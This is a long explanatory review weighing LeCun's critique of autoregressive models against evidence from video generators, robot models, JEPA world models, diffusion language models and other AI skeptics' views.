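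Compression reduces this waste. Cosmos 3's video encoder compresses each block of four frames and 32 × 32 pixels, or 12,288 colour values, into one vector, and the main network works only with these vectors. This is a step towards the abstract representations LeCun wants, but the encoder learns by reconstructing the picture, so it still has to preserve much of the visual detail, such as the texture of a carpet.

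### What Veo 3 can do without extra training

The most optimistic evidence about what video generators learn comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of Google's video generator Veo 3. The researchers gave the model a picture and an instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. They examined 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured. The tasks included outlining objects, showing what burns or floats, and moving a circle through a maze.

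Veo 3 performed several tasks that Google had not trained it for. It solved 78% of mazes on a 5 × 5 grid within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released about half a year earlier. When told to line up the animals in a picture, it kept the right number of animals in up to 93% of cases within ten attempts, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. It scored 0.77 at marking edges, compared with 0.90 for a specialised program.

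Allowing ten attempts is generous, because someone has to pick out the successful video. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the task was to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones. Google's software also has a language model rewrite each prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues think that model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, but it did better than Veo 3 when they typed out the small mazes as text.

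### Physics outside the training range

A model can generate a convincing video of a falling object without having learned how gravity works. To test for this, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of coloured balls that rolled, collided or fell, as described in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. The models had between 22 and 310 million parameters and trained on 30,000 to 3 million videos. The researchers gave each model the first three frames of a new video, had it generate the rest, and used a program to measure the balls' speed in the result.

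For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest of these models had an average error of 0.012 when size and speed were within the training range. The program's own measurement error was 0.010, so this was nearly perfect. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. With 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, a medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358.

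The mistakes suggest that the models copied the most similar example from their training. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. When all the balls in training were red and all the squares blue, the model turned a red square into a ball. Colour had the most influence on which example the model copied, followed by size, speed and shape.

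The models did much better on new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations, and kept ten combinations for testing. After training on six combinations, 67% of the videos for the test scenes looked physically wrong. After training on 60, only 10% did. The number of training videos also grew tenfold, so it's unclear which increase mattered. Most everyday scenes are new combinations of familiar things, so more data may be enough for them. But a person who has learned that balls keep rolling at a constant speed applies this to a faster ball without new examples.

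*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial generators on real footage. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles. Each model gets the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that clip, and generates the next five seconds. The score combines a pixel-by-pixel comparison with measures of where, when and how much things move. One of these measures divides the area where both the real and generated videos show movement by the area where either does. The scale is set so that a second take of the same experiment scores 100%.

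The best model scored 29.5%, and realistic-looking videos were no more likely to be right. The scale is strict, though. If the real and generated movements cover equal areas and half of each overlaps, the score is only about 33%.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and stray movements in 59. After corrections, six newer generators scored between about 25 and 35 out of 100. The scoring formula was also revised, so these scores can't be compared directly with the original 29.5%. They also found that Sora 2, with the original prompts, scored 40.6 in October 2025 but 15.7 the following April. Scores for a commercial service can therefore reflect changes in the product as well as progress in the method.

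In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether video generators follow the gravity, friction or starting speed stated in a prompt. They run each generated scene in a simulator, changing these values until the simulated motion matches the video. They tested ten generators on 100 cases, each with four styles of prompt.

The models barely followed the stated values. For correct videos, the rank correlation between the gravity in the prompt and the gravity recovered from the video was 0.77, but for the ten models it ranged from −0.13 to 0.16. When prompted for the Moon, where gravity is 1.62 metres per second squared, the model with the smallest gravity errors produced motion that matched 11.8, more than on Earth. In another scene, a sliding book tips a can onto a shelf only if the book moves fast enough. One model left the can on the table at both the slower and the faster speed,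 even though the prompt stated what should happen. Across such pairs, the best model got both outcomes right 42% of the time.

A model that predicts well could still fail this test if it couldn't connect the number in the prompt with the scene. This seems to explain some of the failure, because errors on unfamiliar kinds of interaction fell when the researchers added a component that reads numbers and trained further. They had already reduced those errors by training a model on simulated videos with known physical values. These improvements are evidence against a fixed limit, although the improved model still had to learn from examples the researchers designed for the purpose.

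Video models also still struggle with longer chains of events. *Apple-π* (2026) found that they do worse when the outcome of one physical law is the starting point for another, and worse on real footage than on simulations. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators have learned that objects usually fall and liquids flow, but nothing in them enforces the laws of physics.

These results support LeCun's view that realistic video is a poor sign of a world model, but they give less support to his explanation. None of the studies compared a pixel predictor with a predictor of abstract representations trained on the same videos, so the problem could come from the data. Motamed and colleagues suggest another possible cause: a model trained only on video can't learn from the effects of its own actions, so it may confuse causes with coincidences. A predictor of abstract representations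 trained only on video would have the same limitation.

### Language models that see

The leading language models also accept images, and several benchmarks from late 2026 compare them with people on spatial tasks. According to *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has reached human level at two-dimensional spatial reasoning. Other tests are harder. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell where objects would be relative to one another after an imagined change to a scene. In *TuringSpace* (2026), models solve interactive puzzles like the ones websites use to keep out bots, and *MindTopo* (2026) covers properties such as whether a loop is knotted or encloses something.

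| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer, left or right, in real scenes | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Which objects lie within a given distance, in real scenes | 85.6% | 71.3% |
| Interactive spatial puzzles | 74.1% | 94.1% |
| Knots, loops and order: questions (easy level) | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Knots, loops and order: planning (easy level) | 81.9% | 99.9% |

The first two rows come from *FlowBench*, where people and models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is only a rough one. People did better than every untrained model on FlowBench's simulated scenes. In *TuringSpace*, GPT-6 Astra scored lowest, at 52%, on puzzles that involve both space and time. A model with 9 billion parameters, trained in the benchmark's training environment, beat open models more than 250 times its size, so a lack of such training explains at least some of the gap.

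Models also differ a lot when they have to move around and decide where to look. In *SpaceAct* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed 93% of such tasks, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Gemini 4 Argon 66%, while the other seven models averaged 26%. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra told left from right 95% of the time but correctly judged which way an object faces only 57% of the time, though the second figure rests on just six cases. Trouble judging which way objects face would matter to a robot. It would fit an encoder that learned from captions, but the test doesn't establish the cause.

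By these measures, models that take in images and generate text can do much of what LeCun said in 2024 was missing, such as imagining how a scene would look after a change. They still do worse than people on tasks that people find easy. Answering questions about a physical task, such as tying a knot, is also much less demanding than doing it.

### How a robot gets its movements

A vision-language-action model receives camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs a movement. Google DeepMind's 2023 robot model RT-2 represents movements as tokens. It divides the range of each number that describes a movement, such as how far the hand should move forward, into 256 steps and gives each step a token. If a hand can move at most 5 centimetres either way at a time, each step covers about 0.4 millimetres. The model can then generate a movement the same way it generates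 a sentence.

Cosmos 3 keeps the numbers continuous and generates them by removing noise. For a robot's hand, it uses three numbers for the change in position since the last frame, six for the change in rotation and one for how far the gripper is open. The format leaves out the details of each machine's motors, so arms, cars and people can share it, with a small separate layer for each kind of body. Footage from a head-mounted camera becomes training data once software has tracked the wearer's head, wrists and fingertips. This helps because the web has very few recordings of robot commands. But the format doesn't include force, which a person relies on to catch a slipping glass.

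The same network can generate movements from pictures and an instruction, infer which movement connects two successive views, and predict what the camera will see next from a picture and a movement. LeCun considers this last kind of prediction essential and says a driver beside a cliff relies on it. A network that writes its words one token at a time can therefore train on it. The accuracy of its predictions is less certain, since the smaller Cosmos 3 model was one of the ten generators that barely followed the physics in their prompts.

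Web data mostly gives a robot knowledge about objects and instructions. In one demonstration, someone told a robot running RT-2 to pick up the extinct animal, and it chose a plastic dinosaur from the toys on a table. It had learned to grasp toys from its robot training, and the web data enabled it to identify the right one. RT-2's developers noted that the web data did not teach the robot any new motions.

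Homes test this further, because no two kitchens are alike. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated its model π0.5 with robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in the training data, though the robots had practised the same kinds of chores elsewhere. *Cosmos 3* reports that a version of NVIDIA's model trained further on robot recordings scored 39.7 for controlling robots, against 28.1 for π0.5. This is a clear improvement, but NVIDIA measured it itself, and the scores give little indication of how often either model would complete a chore in an unfamiliar home. NVIDIA's own example of the goal is a robot clearing the table after dinner, much like LeCun's example of a ten-year-old.

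### Household robots and learner drivers

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun narrowed his point about cars to level 5, according to IT之家. On the industry's scale, a level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could. A level 4 car also needs no driver, but it can operate only in certain areas or conditions. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried passengers in level 4 taxis since 2020. LeCun's statement is therefore compatible with driverless cars on public roads, which readers can miss when it is shortened to "no self-driving cars".

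Waymo's taxis also show that a machine can learn to drive well, though not the way a teenager does. The company needed years of recorded driving, detailed maps and sensors that measure distance with lasers, which supports LeCun's claim that machines learn inefficiently.

Counting only the teenager's few hours of driving practice also leaves out a lot of preparation. By her first lesson she has spent about sixteen years watching things move, controlling her own body and riding in cars. LeCun's comparison of bytes is meant to measure this experience. A fair test would start with a network already trained on a lot of video and measure how many additional hours of driving it needs. Generators like Cosmos 3 make that test possible, though a poor result wouldn't show whether the video, the training objective or the learning rule was at fault.

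LeCun's demand for a robot that can do a task it has never trained for is harder to meet by collecting more data. A developer can train a robot on recordings of thousands of people loading dishwashers, but the child in LeCun's example can do the chore without any such recordings. RT-2 meets the demand, as in the dinosaur example, only when a new request calls for a familiar motion.

The challenge also applies to every other existing design, including LeCun's own architecture, which has produced neither a robot that handles an unfamiliar household like a ten-year-old nor a car that learns to drive in a few hours. The lack of such machines shows that current AI is missing something, but it can't show that the missing part is incompatible with predicting tokens. To show that, LeCun would need a system built on his architecture that learns physical tasks from less practice than a generative model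 does.

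## Alternatives to token prediction and what they have shown

Calling autoregressive language models a dead end implies that another approach can go further, so the alternatives have to be judged by the same tests. LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of missing or future input instead of the input itself.

### How a JEPA chooses an action

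Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small version that LeCun co-wrote. It chooses actions in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the camera picture oₜ into a representation of 192 numbers: zₜ = enc(oₜ).
2. A predictor takes this representation and an action aₜ, and estimates the next representation: ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ). Applying it H times gives the expected result of H actions.
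3. A cost measures the distance between that result and the goal. The goal is also a picture, which the encoder turns into z_g, so the cost is C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖².
4. A search looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.

The search draws many plans at random, keeps the best, draws new plans around those and repeats. Suppose a robot's hand is 10 centimetres from its goal, the representation is the hand's position, and a plan has two moves. Moves of 6 and 6 end at 12, so their squared error is (12 − 10)², or 4. Moves of 5 and 4 end at 9, with a squared error of 1, and moves of −2 and 3 end at 1, with a squared error of 81. The program drops the last plan and averages the other two, which gives moves of 5.5 and 5. These end at 10.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The robot carries out the first part of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

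The planning cost is an energy in LeCun's sense because it gives each complete plan a single score. In his 2022 paper, LeCun proposed a richer cost, with built-in drives and a trained critic that estimates future costs. The systems tested so far mostly use the distance to a goal image as the cost.

### When every representation is the same

Training minimises the prediction error ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖². A language model's target is a fixed token, but here the encoder also produces the target. If it gives every picture the same representation, say all zeros, the predictor is always right even though the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this representation collapse, and it gives every plan the same score.

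One remedy is to freeze a pretrained encoder. Another is to take the targets from a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the encoder being trained. The second method works in practice, though Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind it is limited.

*LeJEPA* (2025), by LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University, introduced a remedy for collapse with more theory behind it. It requires the representations to follow a bell curve in every direction, and its penalty, SIGReg, tests this by projecting them onto random directions. Collapsed representations all land on one point, so they get a large penalty. LeWorldModel adds SIGReg, computed over 1,024 directions, to the prediction error and needs no second encoder.

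*LeJEPA* claims to prove that this bell-shaped distribution minimises the worst-case error on later tasks. Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg doesn't achieve the distribution in practice, and that requiring it conflicts with the rest of the training objective. With a looser requirement, they matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

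SIGReg also does not prevent one kind of partial collapse. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on DROID, a dataset of videos of people operating robot arms in many places. The background hardly changes within a video, so it is easy to predict, and the encoder kept the background and discarded the robot. Different scenes still had different representations, which was enough to satisfy SIGReg, but planning performance fell to zero.

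The researchers fixed this by training another network to infer the action from two successive representations, which forces the encoder to keep information about the robot. The failure complicates LeCun's case for abstract prediction. He wants a system to ignore unpredictable details such as the texture of a carpet, but a detail can be hard to predict and still be the most important thing in the picture.

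### Impossible videos

Some of the best evidence for predicting representations comes from pairs of videos in which one shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues showed such pairs to V-JEPA, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. They measured its prediction error, the distance between the representation it predicted and the one that followed. They scored a pair as correct if the error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

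V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks, as did the multimodal language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. V-JEPA models trained on only 128 hours of video still did better than chance on IntPhys.

The comparison was uneven, however. The two language models, both from 2024, had no measure of surprise, so they had to say which video was impossible. A network may predict an event well without being able to answer a question about it. VideoMAEv2 also had different training data from V-JEPA. Garrido and colleagues say the results don't show that language models or pixel predictors can't learn intuitive physics.

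One version of V-JEPA was no better than untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions or objects passing through one another. Some of the same researchers later published IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark on which most models scored close to chance while people were nearly always right.

*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) reports a better-controlled experiment, comparing two models that differ only in whether they predict a representation or the raw observation. Predicting representations led to more successful plans as the observations became noisier and the tasks longer, with the biggest advantage on 25-step tasks. This supports LeCun's explanation, but only in a toy world where a point moves on a plane.

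### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

The best-known robot results come from Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, another paper LeCun co-wrote. They trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. Then they froze it and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They tested the resulting model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings.

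The table compares it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements, and with an early version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator. Each percentage comes from ten attempts per laboratory.

| System | Reach a position | Grasp a cup | Grasp a box | Move a cup | Move a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, both laboratories | 100% | 65% | 25% | 80% | 65% |
| Octo, both laboratories | 100% | 15% | 0% | 15% | 10% |
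| V-JEPA 2, second laboratory | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Cosmos, second laboratory | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose an action and Cosmos took four minutes, although V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many candidates. V-JEPA 2 therefore used about 150 times less computing time per candidate, a practical advantage of not generating pictures. The smaller number of candidates may explain part of Cosmos's poor result.

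These tasks are short and simple. The planner looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the hand at most 13 centimetres. To move an object, it received three pictures in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The researchers had therefore divided the task into stages themselves, which probably explains why moving a cup succeeded more often than grasping one. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

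*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of robot video, on top of a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. Given a picture of the final state and no intermediate pictures, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50% and moved them to a new place in 27%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same tasks, but it received its instructions in words and had extra training on DROID, so *RoboJEPA* presents those results only as a reference point.

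French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) counts *RoboJEPA* as part of AMI Labs' work, but the affiliations listed in that paper are Meta's research laboratory and universities in Montreal. *H-JEPA*, published the same week, does come from AMI Labs, which all five of its authors list as an affiliation.

### Errors in imagined futures

To look two steps ahead, a JEPA has to feed its own prediction back into the predictor:

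ẑₜ₊₂ = pred(pred(zₜ, aₜ), aₜ₊₁)

This is autoregressive in the same sense as a language model, and it has the same weakness. Two papers co-authored by LeCun report it. Assran and colleagues write that "autoregressive prediction suffers from error accumulation", and Maes and colleagues describe the same problem.

A simple bound shows when the problem becomes serious. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most g. After n steps, the error is at most

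ε(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) = ε(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

for g other than 1. If g is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10ε. If g is 1, it can reach 50ε after 50 steps, and if g is 1.1, about 1,160ε. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is an example of the first case, because small differences in its starting position disappear. A broom balanced on a palm is an example of the last, because a slight lean soon becomes a fall.

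Such unstable situations are also hard to learn, because an encoder that drops the slight lean makes almost no error in predicting the next picture. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) tries to prevent this by making another network reconstruct a whole series of actions from the first and last representations.

*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) measured how three JEPA models' predictions get worse with distance. The table gives R² for a type of robot arm absent from training. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

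| Steps ahead | A-JEPA | LeWorldModel | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.54 | −1.79 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.39 | −6.26 |

An unfamiliar robot is a severe test, and PLDM's results varied enormously. Even so, all three models lost accuracy with every step, and their rates of loss differed so much that the training method must matter a great deal. The measurements on language models support the same conclusion.

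The remedies are similar too. *RoboJEPA* describes the problem as exposure bias, the term language researchers use, and trains the predictor partly on its own output. Models trained on only two steps at a time performed erratically when an obstacle blocked the direct path to the goal, and larger ones were often no better. Models trained on ten steps at a time improved steadily with more training. The researchers also raised the image resolution, so the longer sequences may not explain all of the improvement.

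*H-JEPA* reduces the number of predictions instead. It stacks predictors, each predicting further ahead than the one below, and the upper levels set intermediate goals for the lower ones. In the four-level version described in *WARP-JEPA* (2026), one prediction covers 5 steps at the bottom level and 40 at the top, so the top level needs an eighth as many predictions to cover the same number of steps.

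A model with three levels got a simulated four-legged robot to its goal in a maze 73% of the time, compared with 18% for a single-level model. The upper levels kept the robot's position and dropped the posture of its legs, which made progress through the maze easier to measure. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%. The three-level model did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train it. Zhang and colleagues also planned movements for videos of real robots and compared them with what the human operator had done, but no robot carried out these plans.

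These planning horizons are much shorter than GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps, but GPT-5 had the exact rules in its prompt, while a JEPA has to learn the effects of its actions from images.

### Text that is not written in order

Diffusion language models are a more direct test of whether autoregressive generation limits language models, because they learn from the same kind of text as ordinary models but don't write it from left to right. An answer starts as a row of blanks. In each round, the model predicts all the remaining blanks at once, using the words on both sides, and keeps the most probable predictions. It can therefore fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning.

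When the model fills in several tokens at once, it chooses them independently, which can produce mismatches such as "New Angeles". Filling in one token per round prevents this but gives up the speed advantage. In the basic method, the model also can't correct a token after filling it in, though some later versions can erase tokens and try again.

The order in which a model writes its answer makes a large difference on some puzzles. *Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that small diffusion models solved 100% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 20.7% for autoregressive models. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, the diffusion models solved 91.5% of problems and the autoregressive models 45.8%. This fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding that a network can fail when it has to commit to the first step before working out the last.

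The advantage disappears on general tests. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 65.4% for Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. LLaDA was clearly better at school mathematics and worse on several tests of common sense. It was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, but the data also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of methods.

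Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion had similarly mixed results in May 2025. It scored 30.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 28.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small autoregressive model. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 40.4%, compared with 56.5% for Flash-Lite. Google presented speed as the model's main attraction.

Removing token-by-token generation has produced faster models and better results on puzzles that are easier to solve in a different order, but no clear overall gain at the same model size. This suggests that generating one token at a time is not the main thing holding language models back. The results are weaker evidence about LeCun's full position, since a diffusion language model still learns from text and has no model of how actions change the world.

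### Energy-based transformers

In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) built a network that scores predictions, as LeCun recommends. It takes the text so far and a candidate prediction, and outputs one number, the energy. The model starts with a random guess and changes it in small steps that lower the energy. It can take more steps for a difficult prediction, so computation per token can vary.

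The researchers report that their models improved up to 35% faster than ordinary transformers as training grew, and that running extra steps when the models were used improved results on language tasks. But each step requires additional calculation, and training took roughly 3.3 to 6.6 times as much computation as for a standard transformer. The largest model had only about 800 million parameters, so any claim that the faster improvement would eventually make up for the extra computation is an extrapolation.

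The language version is still autoregressive. It lowers the energy of one token's prediction before moving on to the next, and it never scores the answer as a whole. It therefore addresses LeCun's complaint about fixed computation but not the one about planning.

### Hybrids and untested ground

Several systems already combine the two approaches. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model. The combined system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, which was the best result at the time for a system of about 8 billion parameters. LeCun and some of his future colleagues at AMI Labs published VL-JEPA, a model for pictures and language with 1.6 billion parameters. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it matched the best models with 2 billion parameters on visual tasks while turning its representations into text 2.85 times less often.

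World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes an autoregressive diffusion model for text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. A developer who wants a world model therefore has options besides LeCun's design and a chatbot.

A JEPA planner could use a language model only to interpret people's requests. To have a JEPA-controlled robot tidy a kitchen, someone would currently have to show it a picture of that kitchen already tidy. *H-JEPA* lists specifying goals in words as future work.

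Researchers tested these planners on reaching, grasping, pushing and moving objects, and on navigating simulated rooms and mazes. The tests did not include proving theorems, writing programs or holding conversations. French Tech Journal reports that researchers are now applying JEPA to financial data and driving.

JEPA has had much less time and money than language models. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion before publishing any research of its own, according to LeMagIT. The largest training run in *RoboJEPA* used 9.5 × 10²² operations, less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. But more computation alone may not be enough. Zholus and colleagues fitted a curve to their models' prediction errors and found that, with the current data and training method, the largest models were already close to where the curve flattens out.

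## How the leading skeptics differ on what is missing

Like LeCun, Richard Sutton, Gary Marcus, François Chollet, Fei-Fei Li, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy have all expressed doubts that language models are enough for human-level AI. They disagree about what is missing, though press reports tend to treat them as one camp. In several cases, one skeptic proposes a remedy that another considers a mistake. The number of prominent skeptics is therefore weaker evidence for LeCun's premises than it appears.

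### Sutton and Silver: learning from consequences

Sutton argues that language models have no goals. He made the case in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In Sutton's view, predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because the prediction changes nothing in the world. A text records what a person did in some situation, but not what would have happened if the model had acted instead.

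Five months earlier, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, had proposed a remedy in the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They want agents that learn from one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, with rewards based on measured results instead of people's opinions of an answer. Their example is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and activity for months and learns which advice helps. As evidence they cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by practising with a proof checker.

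Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, he says it is absurd to claim PhD-level expertise for something whose weights never change. He also calls synthetic training data "a big mistake". He argues that the world is vastly more complex than any simulation of it, so an agent has to keep adjusting to the part it is in. Javed adds that experts must decide which synthetic data are worth generating. They would have to work out how a drone that navigates by echo, like a bat, should fly before they could produce the right data for it.

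Their remedy gives each weight its own learning rate, usually a tiny one, so that a new example changes only a few weights and preserves old knowledge. It also keeps adding units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the network's initial variety. Javed thinks developers would have to train a model from scratch this way.

The interviewers pointed out that the code editor Cursor already updates the weights of its autocomplete model from users' behaviour. Javed accepted this as continual learning but called it inefficient, since it pools data from thousands of people and no single user can teach the model something specific.

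Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Many developers took it as support for scaling language models, and Sutton has since corrected that reading more than he has changed his mind. He now considers the models a good example of the lesson because they scaled enormously, but also a bad one because they did so on a finite supply of human text. He still calls them an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, which he estimates is 20% or a quarter of intelligence.

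Sutton's claim about goals is weaker than his claim about learning. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objects that the goals need not be the system's own, since an intelligent servant pursues someone else's. Reasoning models have also been trained on the outcomes of their own attempts. Sutton responds that in mathematics, Lean supplies the rules, so the system doesn't have to discover them. LeCun instead attributes the models' success in mathematics to the manipulation of symbols.

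### Marcus and Chollet: rules and programs

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need explicit symbols, rules and some innate structure. His best example, now decades old, is a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers from even examples only, such as 1010 and 0110. The last digit is always 0, so the network learns to write 0 there. Given 1011, it answers 1010. A person sees the rule "the output equals the input" and applies it to any number, which requires something like the variable x in algebra.

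Transformers pass this test easily because attention can copy tokens. But the underlying worry still applies, since Kang and colleagues' video generators failed at speeds outside their training data.

Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines networks with symbolic programs and stored knowledge. In *Open letter responding to Yann LeCun*, he cites AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for geometry problems, as a success for this approach. In a keynote in October 2025 he still called language models "deeply flawed imitators", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, and said scaling laws are empirical observations, not properties of the universe. On 6 September 2026 he estimated that GPT-6 Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria for AGI he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca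 la llegada*.

Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this definition, a system that has memorised a million solutions may be very useful without being very intelligent. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the focus on ever-larger models blurred this distinction between skill and intelligence. He thinks current networks are good at abstraction based on degrees of similarity, as in recognising a face, but poor at abstraction based on exact shared structure, as when a programmer notices that two functions do the same job.

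His remedy is to have networks guide a search for programs. If a program has ten steps and each could be any of 100 operations, there are 10²⁰ candidates. If a network can narrow each step to three likely operations, only 59,049 remain, and a computer can test them all. Chollet (2025) wrote in the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

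### Li, Sutskever and Karpathy

Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet image dataset, says language models lack spatial intelligence. In a November 2025 essay, "From Words to Worlds", she called them "wordsmiths in the dark" and wrote that leading models did little better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. Her company, World Labs, builds models that generate consistent three-dimensional scenes and are meant to show how a scene changes after an action. Her claim about distance is now outdated, given GPT-6 Astra's results on *FlowBench*, though the model is still well behind people on interactive spatial puzzles. She has not publicly retreated from her broader diagnosis.

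Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. His example was a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He compared such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

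This was a change of emphasis for Sutskever, one of the people most responsible for scaling. In 2023 he had argued that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality behind the text. A few days after the 2025 interview, he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important will continue to be missing". He wants systems that learn on the job, but has not published a method.

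Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said companies could not employ an agent as they would an intern, partly because it wouldn't remember what they told it. He also thinks models memorise too much, and suggests a small "cognitive core" that keeps the ability to reason but looks facts up instead of memorising them. R&D World notes that he has described models that solve complex mathematical problems yet struggle with "some very dumb problems". Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he found it brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

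Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents. In October 2025 they were little help with his own project, but by January 2026 he was writing that they produced most of his code.

### LeCun among the skeptics

LeCun shares some views with nearly all the other skeptics. Like Sutton, he wants agents that predict the consequences of their actions and use those predictions to plan. Like Li, he thinks text leaves out the physical world, and like Chollet, he judges intelligence by how quickly a system learns. The Decoder compares him to Marcus because both think language models imitate the patterns of language without understanding causes. According to Brown University, he said in a April 2026 appearance there that "AI sucks" because systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart. He differs from the others in his remedy, a learned world model that predicts abstract representations.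 He has changed his mind about mathematics, as his slides from 2023 show, but he still thinks a different core is needed.

Chollet and Marcus have tied their views to tests that others can run. Most of the other entries in the last column below are inferences from what each person says is missing.

| Skeptic | Missing ingredient | Remedy | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Silver | Goals, and learning from the results of actions | Reinforcement learning that never stops | A model with frozen weights that improves at a job for months as fast as people do |
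| Marcus | Symbols, rules and innate structure | Neurosymbolic systems | A purely neural system that meets most of his ten criteria |
| Chollet | Efficient acquisition of new skills | Program search guided by networks | Failure to find new tasks that people learn more efficiently than AI |
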